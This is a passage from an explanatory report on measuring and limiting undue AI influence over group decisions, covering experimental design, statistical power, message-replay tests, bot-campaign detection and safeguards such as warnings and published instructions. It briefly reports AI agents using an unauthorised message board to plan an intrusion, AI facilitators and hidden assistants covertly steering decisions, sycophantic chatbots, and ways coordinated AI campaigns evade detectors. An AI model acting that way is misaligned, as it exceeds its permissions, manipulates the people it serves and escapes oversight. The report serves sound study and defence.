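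A facilitator's summary has to mention one proposal first, but the facilitator's developer has no right to pick the order that helps a favourite rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses similar reasoning against the claim that "nudges", which are subtle changes to how a choice appears, are acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. Although a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, the passenger still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

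Measurements can detect an AI's influence on a group, but judging whether that influence is undue requires a norm. Córdova and colleagues' AI facilitators raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best job candidate by 24 percentage points, which most hiring panels would welcome. If an AI raised support for the need rule by as much, group members would disagree about whether it had helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers also disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

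Asking members whether they reject the direction in which the AI pushed them may not reveal undue influence. After the discussion, the AI may already have changed the opinions they answer with, and beforehand, they have to imagine influence they haven't yet experienced. Researchers can test whether an AI's arguments carried too much weight by having different speakers present the same arguments, as Song and colleagues did with one agent and with several.

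### What each test can find

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assign groups at random to no AI or a different AI | The AI's average effect, however it came about | What happened in one particular group |
| Compare the results for each option | Money or votes that move while agreement stays the same | Small shifts, unless there are many groups |
| Hold private votes before and after | Changes of mind, and public agreement that members don't share | Whether the AI or a person changed their minds |
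| Replay the discussion without the AI's messages, or with its stance reversed | Messages on which the decision depended | How real people would have reacted |
| Trace words and ideas into the final text | Wording that came from the AI | Options and objections that the AI left out |
| Recount without the AI's vote | A deciding vote | Persuasion |

### Comparing groups

Random assignment makes groups with and without an AI alike on average, apart from the AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments that used random assignment, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. The second experiment also varied whether the bot appeared as a participant or a moderator, and whether its label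 said it was an AI, so that the effect of the label could be separated from the effect of the bot's presence.

Researchers need several groups in each condition, however they assign people. With only one group per condition, as in the tangram game in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, a difference between conditions could come from a single unusual group.

The comparison also has to suit the question. Comparing two models can show that one favours the need rule more than the other. If both favour it equally, the comparison will show no difference, even if they have changed many decisions. This could happen, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly slanted people's writing in the same direction. Researchers can detect a bias that all the models share only by comparing groups that have an AI with groups that don't.

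An average can hide influence too. If an AI moves half the committees ten points towards the need rule and the other half ten points away from it, its average effect is zero. But the results would be more spread out than in committees without an AI, so researchers should compare the spread as well as the average.

Overall agreement is an even poorer guide, because three members who all choose a 50/30/20 split agree as much as three who all choose 20/30/50. The charity facilitators may have shifted money while agreement barely changed, and only comparing the amounts given to each option could show this.

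But testing more options raises the chance of a false alarm. If neither charity facilitator had any effect and the 18 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 60%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.28%. Naming one option in advance avoids the need for this stricter threshold.

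### How many groups does it take?

The number of groups needed in each arm of an experiment (with and without the AI) is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between groups and δ is the shift that researchers want to detect. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Suppose σ is 20 percentage points and δ is 5.5, the larger of the two shifts reported for the Global Fund for Women. Then n is about 208, so the experiment needs 416 groups in total. The table also shows how the number changes with the question. Its last row uses the equivalent formula for percentages.

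| What the experiment should detect | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| A 5.5-point shift in one option named in advance | 208 |
| A 5.5-point shift in any of 18 comparisons | 389 |
| An 11-point shift in one option named in advance | 52 |
| A rise from 45% to 60% in committees that adopt the need rule | 173 |

Parisi and colleagues had only about 75 groups per condition for the women's charity. If the standard deviation were 20, a study of that size would detect a 5.5-point shift just 39% of the time. When such a study does find a significant shift, the estimate tends to be too large, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. The real standard deviation may be lower than 20, which would make the evidence stronger.

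The researchers needed fewer groups to study agreement because they could compare each group's agreement when an AI took part with its agreement when none did. This removes lasting differences between groups, such as a talkative member. They couldn't make this comparison for a single charity, because each group discussed each charity only once.

Suppose the housing committee meets once a month and tests its own AI by including it in every other meeting. Holding 416 meetings would take almost 35 years. After ten meetings with the AI and ten without, the committee could reliably detect only shifts of about 25 points or more. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that results are independent, but members remember what they decided last time. A single committee can therefore rarely prove from its own record that an AI steered its decisions.

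Committees that use the same AI could combine their results. Córdova and colleagues did something similar when they pooled the groups that had a shared facilitator with those that had private ones. Each kind of facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28. Pooling narrowed the interval only modestly, to between 1.28 and 5.64, because it added no groups without an AI.

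Pooling is harder when committees vote on different rules. They could measure something all their decisions have in common, such as the share of money going to the smallest project. They would have to choose this measure before looking at the results, because otherwise they could keep trying measures until one showed a shift.

### Private votes before and after

Private ballots taken before and after a discussion can help show how a decision changed. If members' preferences stayed the same but the outcome isn't what those preferences would normally produce, the order of votes or the wording of the ballot may be responsible. If their preferences changed, someone persuaded them, but it may have been another member rather than the AI.

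Two ballots also can't show when people changed their minds. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate a claim before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages and again at the end. Of the 84 people whose ratings they sorted into patterns, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed the change. Ratings taken only at the start and end would have missed the early peak, which matters if a committee votes halfway through.

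A committee could hold a quick private ballot after each of the AI's messages. This would show less about the AI's influence than it would in a conversation between the AI and one person, because other members would also be speaking between ballots. Frequent voting could also affect the result by making people reluctant to contradict their earlier answers.

### Replaying the discussion

If the members are AI agents, researchers can run the same discussion again without certain messages. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, uses this to find out which messages led an agent to break a rule. Let h(S) be how strongly the agent favours an action over the alternative after reading the set of messages S, and let M be all the messages. Then, for message i,

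necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages).

If two messages make the same argument and either would be enough to change the outcome, a test that removes one message at a time would miss both, because removing one changes nothing. In conversations where Chidichimo had planted such a pair, agents broke the rule in 99% of replays. Removing the single most necessary message lowered this to 81%, while removing the set of messages that the method selected lowered it to 7%. To test an AI member's influence, researchers should therefore remove all its messages at once, along with those of any other AI that makes the same case.

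Deleting the AI's messages from a transcript doesn't remove its influence on what others said. In Chidichimo's study of unscripted conversations, the messages that explained a violation included at least one from another agent in 74% of cases. This rose to 95% when Chidichimo also traced what had shaped the deciding agent's own earlier replies. A fair replay has to start just before the AI first speaks and regenerate everything after that.

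Removal also misses information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, as *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out. An AI that strengthened an existing majority would therefore appear to have no influence. Silence can also be an unnatural comparison. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) recommends replacing a message with others that the same speaker might plausibly have sent. For the housing committee, a natural alternative would be an AI that argues just as well for the opposite rule. If the decision changes to match the AI's stance, the AI is steering it. If both versions lead to the same decision, but the committee decides differently without an AI, the AI's presence matters more than its stance.

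*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tests how a speaker's style affects the other agents by replaying 30 games from saved points with the speaker's wording changed. One replay proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and some votes change even when the wording doesn't. The paper therefore compares each rewritten version with unaltered replays.

Finding the influential messages does not show that their influence was undue. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, Chidichimo's removals cut the rate at which agents repeated a wrong vote from 89% to 39%, but they also cut the rate for correct votes from 92% to 54%.

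People can't forget a meeting and hold it again, so a replay of a human discussion needs AI stand-ins, which may behave differently. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each agent the answer a real person had chosen before discussing a logic puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement. The simulated groups did so in 85% of cases, or 96% when the model reasoned at length before answering. On a reworded version of the puzzle, 74% of the simulated groups that reasoned at length agreed on a wrong answer. If the housing committee's stand-ins all accepted an AI's proposal, that would therefore be weak evidence that the real members would have accepted it.

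A more limited replay avoids simulating people because only the AI has to respond again. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) keeps a real conversation fixed, rewrites one thing the person said and checks how the AI's next reply changes. This measures the person's influence on the AI, but a committee needs to know how the AI influences its members.

### Tracing words, ideas and votes

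A group can also examine the text it adopted. The conceptual-lexical ratio from the tangram game separates an AI's contribution to lasting ideas from its contribution to words. Zaghouani proposes tracing a clause of a joint statement to its sources. Software would score the clause's similarity to every member's contribution, then generate the clause again with the likely sources removed, a test known as a knockout. The knockout complements the similarity score because similar wording doesn't prove that one person influenced another. But a knockout only works if an AI wrote the statement, and no method that starts from the final text can trace an exception or an appeals procedure that the AI left out.

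People can also pass on an AI's ideas in their own words. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) simulated channels on the messaging service Telegram and added accounts that promoted an invented story. In two runs where ordinary channels could see these accounts, the ordinary channels forwarded the accounts' posts only two to five times but retold the story in 46 posts of their own in one run and 31 in the other. All the channels were AI agents, so people might have repeated the story less. On a committee, a similar process could make an AI's idea look like a human member's.

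Members can check whether different wording would have changed a decision by applying both versions to real cases. For example, changing "low income" to "documented low income" matters if it disqualifies a project, but makes no difference yet if the same projects qualify under both.

Votes are easier to check. Suppose a larger committee adopts a rule by 7–4, and three of the seven votes in favour came from AI members that run on one model. Removing any one of those votes leaves 6–4, so none seems decisive alone, but removing all three leaves a 4–4 tie, so they were decisive together. This recount takes a minute and needs no other groups for comparison, but it assumes that people would have voted the same way without the AI members.

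Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript is a less useful way to measure an AI's influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Such tactics may still be a good reason to object to an AI, because the paper treats trying to bypass someone's reasoning as a separate harm from a bad outcome.

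### Why satisfaction is not a test

Members can only judge what they notice. Someone who never heard a strong objection won't miss it, and someone the AI persuaded will probably like the result. In Parisi and colleagues' second study, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with either AI facilitator and without one, although groups with a facilitator gave less to the women's charity. People who cared more about how the money was divided had the strongest reason to object to steering, but they were less likely to prefer having no facilitator.

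Low ratings can also mislead. Yan and colleagues' contrarian AI made people feel less safe to speak, yet their answers on the survival task improved. Reported fairness has the same weakness because it reflects how members saw the procedure. A low rating is still a good reason to investigate, but members may also give high ratings when they have been steered.

### Spotting an AI that nobody declared

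All these tests assume that the group knows which participants are AIs. Yan and colleagues' participants recognised 30.8% of AI teammates but also took 27.6% of humans for AI. If members of the housing committee, which has five people and one hidden AI, had the same detection rates, a member who accused another participant of being the AI would be right about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the other five at random.

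Yan and colleagues hadn't warned anyone that a teammate might be an AI. People are better at spotting an AI when they are looking for one. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked in groups and then tried to tell who was human. People were right 72% of the time and AI agents 47%. Practice may also help. Schoolchildren in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) had about 50% higher odds of identifying the AI on the second day of a group game than on the first.

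Bots that learn to avoid detection are harder to catch. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.45 for people trying to detect such bots. The F1 score combines the share of bots caught with the share of accusations that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

AI-text detectors make few false accusations if they flag only text that they confidently classify as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when nearly any flag would be a mistake. Both had low false-positive rates, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted less certain results and essays that it labelled a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because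 they didn't know which applicants had used AI.

These detectors also identify AI-written text rather than AI participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran one on the writing of their 1,500 human participants, and it flagged 92 of them. Some may have used AI to write their messages, and the detector may have been wrong about others. A committee that excluded everyone the detector flagged could lose a member who had only asked a chatbot to correct their grammar.

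### Finding accounts that work together

One person might control many AI accounts in a large consultation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested whether software can find such accounts by adding AI-written campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels. They report the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5.

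| Signal | Easiest campaign to catch | AUC | Change that hides it | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copies one message | 1.00 | Rewords every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting time | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Posts its message four times a day | 1.00 | Posts a vague message once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

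Even when a detector's figures look good, as the last ones do, most of the channels it flags can be ordinary, because ordinary channels greatly outnumber those in a campaign. Among the ten channels that the detector ranked as most suspicious, at most one on average belonged to the quiet campaign. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for the louder campaigns, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign whose channels each wrote in a different voice. At the latter rate, with ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, the detector would flag eight channels correctly and about 32 wrongly.

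The mistakes also affected some political groups far more than others. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small. It tended to flag channels that relay the same sources. In the cooperative's consultation, it might flag tenants who had copied points from their association's leaflet.

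Detection may get harder as more people write with AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the campaigns among simulated channels, the ordinary channels were already about 40 times more alike than real ones, and every detector failed. Some of the wrongly flagged ordinary channels had picked up the campaign's story, so a detector may mistake people persuaded by a campaign for participants in it.

AI agents can also coordinate where the group can't see. According to Chidichimo, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 used an unauthorised message board to plan an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. A committee with only the transcript of its own meeting would have no such messages to examine.

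Verifying that every account belongs to a real person would avoid some of these errors, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) notes that millions of people lack identification and that verified accounts can be hijacked. Verification also would not stop a verified member from pasting in text written by an AI.

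## Which safeguards have been tested?

A group that can't reliably detect undue influence can still try to limit it in advance. The easiest safeguard is to warn members that an AI may be biased, but general warnings have mostly failed in experiments. Showing people the AI's instructions worked better, roughly halving its persuasive effect in private chats. Other measures, such as private votes before the AI speaks, are based on what is known about how AI influences groups, but most of the evidence for them comes from people deciding alone.

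### Why a warning may not help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

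In the second experiment, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The researchers warned some participants about the AI's bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in participants' opinions towards the AI's position.

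The study could have missed a small benefit. If the researchers split these participants evenly among four groups (no AI, AI alone, AI with a warning and AI with a debriefing), a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. Accounting for participants' earlier opinions would make the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

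A warning is hard to act on if people can't tell where the influence occurs. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that most participants noticed neither the autocomplete's bias nor its effect on them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about replays of their writing sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically for two seconds, and often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then judged the AI's idea instead of finishing their own. They felt in full control because they could edit everything, but their essays tended to cover the topics the AI had suggested, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A writer who has been warned might therefore reject a biased sentence but still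 write about its topic.

Williams-Ceci suggests that opinions may change because people adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to remember. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing changed opinions less than writing with the AI did. If the act of writing contributes to the change, a debriefing afterward comes too late to prevent it.

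Warnings have also had little effect on other kinds of AI influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and it took their side. Warning them about its flattery reduced their trust in it, but not their sense that it understood and cared about them. Their belief that they were in the right fell by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations (confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03). The paper suggests that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

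*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific warning. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five, picked at random, was sponsored. With a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled each sponsored book, 55.5% still chose one. The published standard errors imply that the warning and labels could have lowered the share by as much as 12.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 1 point.

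### Publishing the AI's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had more success when they showed people a chatbot's actual instructions. The estimated effect was protective for all 60 policies they tested. People who saw the instructions argued back more, but they didn't leave the conversation early. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

Knowing the AI's position may help people recognise its arguments and prepare objections. This is harder with autocomplete, where the AI's words become part of the person's own text. But Salvi and colleagues also used specific labels, and most people still chose a promoted book. They may have seen little harm in that, whereas members of the housing cooperative who would lose money under a rule have more reason to resist.

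*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's suggestions after learning about its value biases. Relying less on suggestions may not protect people's opinions, however, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions.

Halving an AI's influence on each person can still leave a large effect on a vote. Among the cooperative's 101 residents, a five-point shift raised the need rule's chance of passing from 16% to 50%. If publishing the instructions halves that shift, the rule passes about 31% of the time.

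Publishing the AI's instructions costs little, but members may then resist its good arguments too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives organisations a reason not to publish honestly. The researchers therefore recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit, and add that the effect may fade as people get used to the notices. The instructions also don't reveal bias that comes from the model's training.

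### Seating the AI at the table, at the edge or in another room

A group can also change how prominent the AI is. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, asked 18 pairs of people who knew each other to hold three video discussions with a talking AI called Lisa. They advised a fictional school on its pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the design of a school on Mars. The AI had its own preference in each discussion and tried to nudge the pair towards it, but the pair didn't know this. Each pair used three setups:

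- At the table, Lisa appeared beside the two people and could speak whenever the conversation paused.
- At the edge, Lisa appeared smaller and could raise a hand, but couldn't speak until the pair invited it to the table. They could send it back at any time.
- In a separate room, each person could consult Lisa privately, and it couldn't hear the main discussion.

Participants' ratings of how much the AI had influenced their decision did not differ significantly between the setups. This is weak evidence that the setup makes no difference, because there were only 18 pairs and people often fail to notice influence. Every discussion included the AI, so the experiment also can't show how much the AI changed any decision.

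In the recordings, when Lisa was at the table, the two people often challenged it together, usually after the one with stronger preferences had objected. But they also treated it like a colleague, inviting it to speak when the conversation slowed and asking it to check points they already agreed on, which gave it more chances to promote its preference. Some said they held back from interrupting or criticising it because their partner was watching.

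Starting the AI, Lisa, at the edge gave pairs time to develop their own ideas first, but most soon invited it in, often out of curiosity, and kept it in even when it annoyed them. Removing it could require an awkward negotiation. One person gave in, saying, "I don't want her in [but] you can invite her." The power to exclude an AI is a weak safeguard if people have to disagree with a colleague to use it.

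The separate room removed that pressure, and people could leave out advice they found unhelpful. But they questioned the AI less, because it agreed with them while adding its own ideas. One pair had settled on cultural experiences for the citizenship course, but after consulting Lisa separately, they came back talking about trade. Some people also used the AI against their partner, for example by asking for the argument that would best "destroy" the partner's reasoning.

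Johnson and colleagues suggest letting members signal, without having to negotiate, that they don't want to hear from the AI, and automatically making the AI less prominent when people stop engaging with it. They tested neither idea. The housing committee could try a simpler version by moving the AI back to the edge after each answer, so that nobody has to ask for its removal.

### Five more measures

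The table lists five other measures that a committee could adopt, with the closest evidence discussed below.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote privately before the AI speaks | Experiments on people deciding alone | Members may resist correct advice |
| Consult several different models | Prediction tasks with simple AI advisers | More to read, and confusion when advisers split |
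| Limit the number of AI members | One group for each share of AI agents | Fewer ideas and objections from AI |
| Let people control the options and the order of votes | Voting arithmetic and discussions among AI agents | More work, and people can steer too |
| Reserve the right to reject the AI's draft | Students deciding on AI edits to their writing | Time, and reasons that may be superficial |

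### Voting before the AI speaks

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiments, people who first wrote down their own judgment followed a wrong majority less often. A private vote before the AI speaks might protect committee members in the same way. It would also give them a record to compare with their later votes.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by customer reviews and an AI summary in either order. The summary influenced people more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. A committee could therefore read its members' own statements before any AI summary of them.

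People who are sure of their first answer also seem harder to sway. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after accounting for whether the AI and the person were right. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that writing an answer down makes people more confident.

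Safeguards that help people resist an AI's influence may also lead them to ignore good advice. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, members who hold more firmly to their first views are harder for a persistent AI to move, but they also respond less to one another. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote better essays if they worked alone before using an AI, but having the AI from the start helped those under time pressure.

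Private votes may also fail to prevent facilitators from influencing a group's decision. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, members privately chose their own percentages before each discussion, yet the facilitators may still have shifted money between charities. Every group voted this way, so the experiment can't show whether any shift would have been larger without the private votes.

### Consulting several models

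Several AI advisers can correct one another's mistakes if their errors are independent. When three such advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. A majority of advisers that always make the same mistakes is no more accurate than one adviser.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people one, three or five AI advisers for 50 yes-or-no predictions. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one when predicting incomes (73.7% compared with 70.6%) or speed-dating choices, but not when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

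Disagreement among advisers made people more independent, as the results for panels of three show.

| Task and advisers' votes | Kept own correct answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the majority when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 21% | 90% |
| Income, 2–1 | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending, 3–0 | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 75% | 31% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 32% | 59% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 65% | 37% |

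One dissenting adviser seemed to protect people from a wrong majority but also made them less willing to follow a correct one. The level of agreement among advisers was not assigned at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of this pattern. When five advisers split 3–2, people's accuracy did not reliably improve after they read the advice.

The advisers were simple decision programs that Tsuchiya and Baba chose for their varied predictions, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Language models from different companies may be less independent, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that such models mostly slanted people's writing the same way. Models known to disagree about the sharing rules would protect a committee better than models that merely come from different companies.

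### Limiting AI members and controlling the agenda

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* recommends keeping the share of AI participants low in groups that want people to keep shaping their own norms, and suggests that a moderate share might help groups avoid agreeing too soon. Its experiment had only one group at each share, so it can't establish a safe limit.

A limit also wouldn't stop a single persistent AI from supplying a definition that nobody questions. Another option is to tell the AI to adopt members' wording. In that experiment, this reduced the AI's influence on ideas but didn't reliably change how much the group agreed. Either measure could deprive the group of useful objections.

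Human control of the agenda matters when members' preferences form a cycle, because whoever sets the order of votes can then choose the winner. The committee could take that power away from the AI by drawing lots for the order or by having everyone rank all the rules on one ballot. It would still need to agree in advance how to break a cycle.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, AI delegates had more influence when they spoke last or wrote more, so speaking order and message length may need rules too. Asking for specific amounts also helped a delegate, though less if its instructions told it to exaggerate. Rotating the speaking order would share out the advantage of going last. A word limit might reduce the advantage of longer messages, but it could also cut useful explanations. Both suggestions are inferences from discussions among AI agents.

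An agenda controlled by people can still be biased, because people can steer a group too, as the moderators in Spada and Vreeland's study did. People who write the options with an AI's help may also take their topics from it, as the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study did. The committee would do better to list its own options before asking the AI for any it has missed.

### Rejecting the AI's draft

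The right to reject a draft protects a group only if members use it. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study could edit or ignore every suggestion, and this helped convince them that they were in control.

People may judge an AI's suggestions more carefully if they have to justify accepting them. In a randomised experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) found that students who had to explain in writing why they adopted an AI's edits became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. But some wrote superficial reasons, and others didn't know enough about the subject to judge the edits. A committee could ask members to explain how each clause of an AI's draft would affect a particular project. This would take longer than just approving the draft, and there is no answer key to show whether a sharing rule is flawed.

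Members also need an alternative to the AI's draft, because they may accept a rule they dislike if rejecting it would leave the cooperative without one. A member could write a second draft, though this would use up some of the time that the AI saved. The Habermas Machine's round of critiques takes less time because members can ask for changes without starting again, but the AI still writes the revision.
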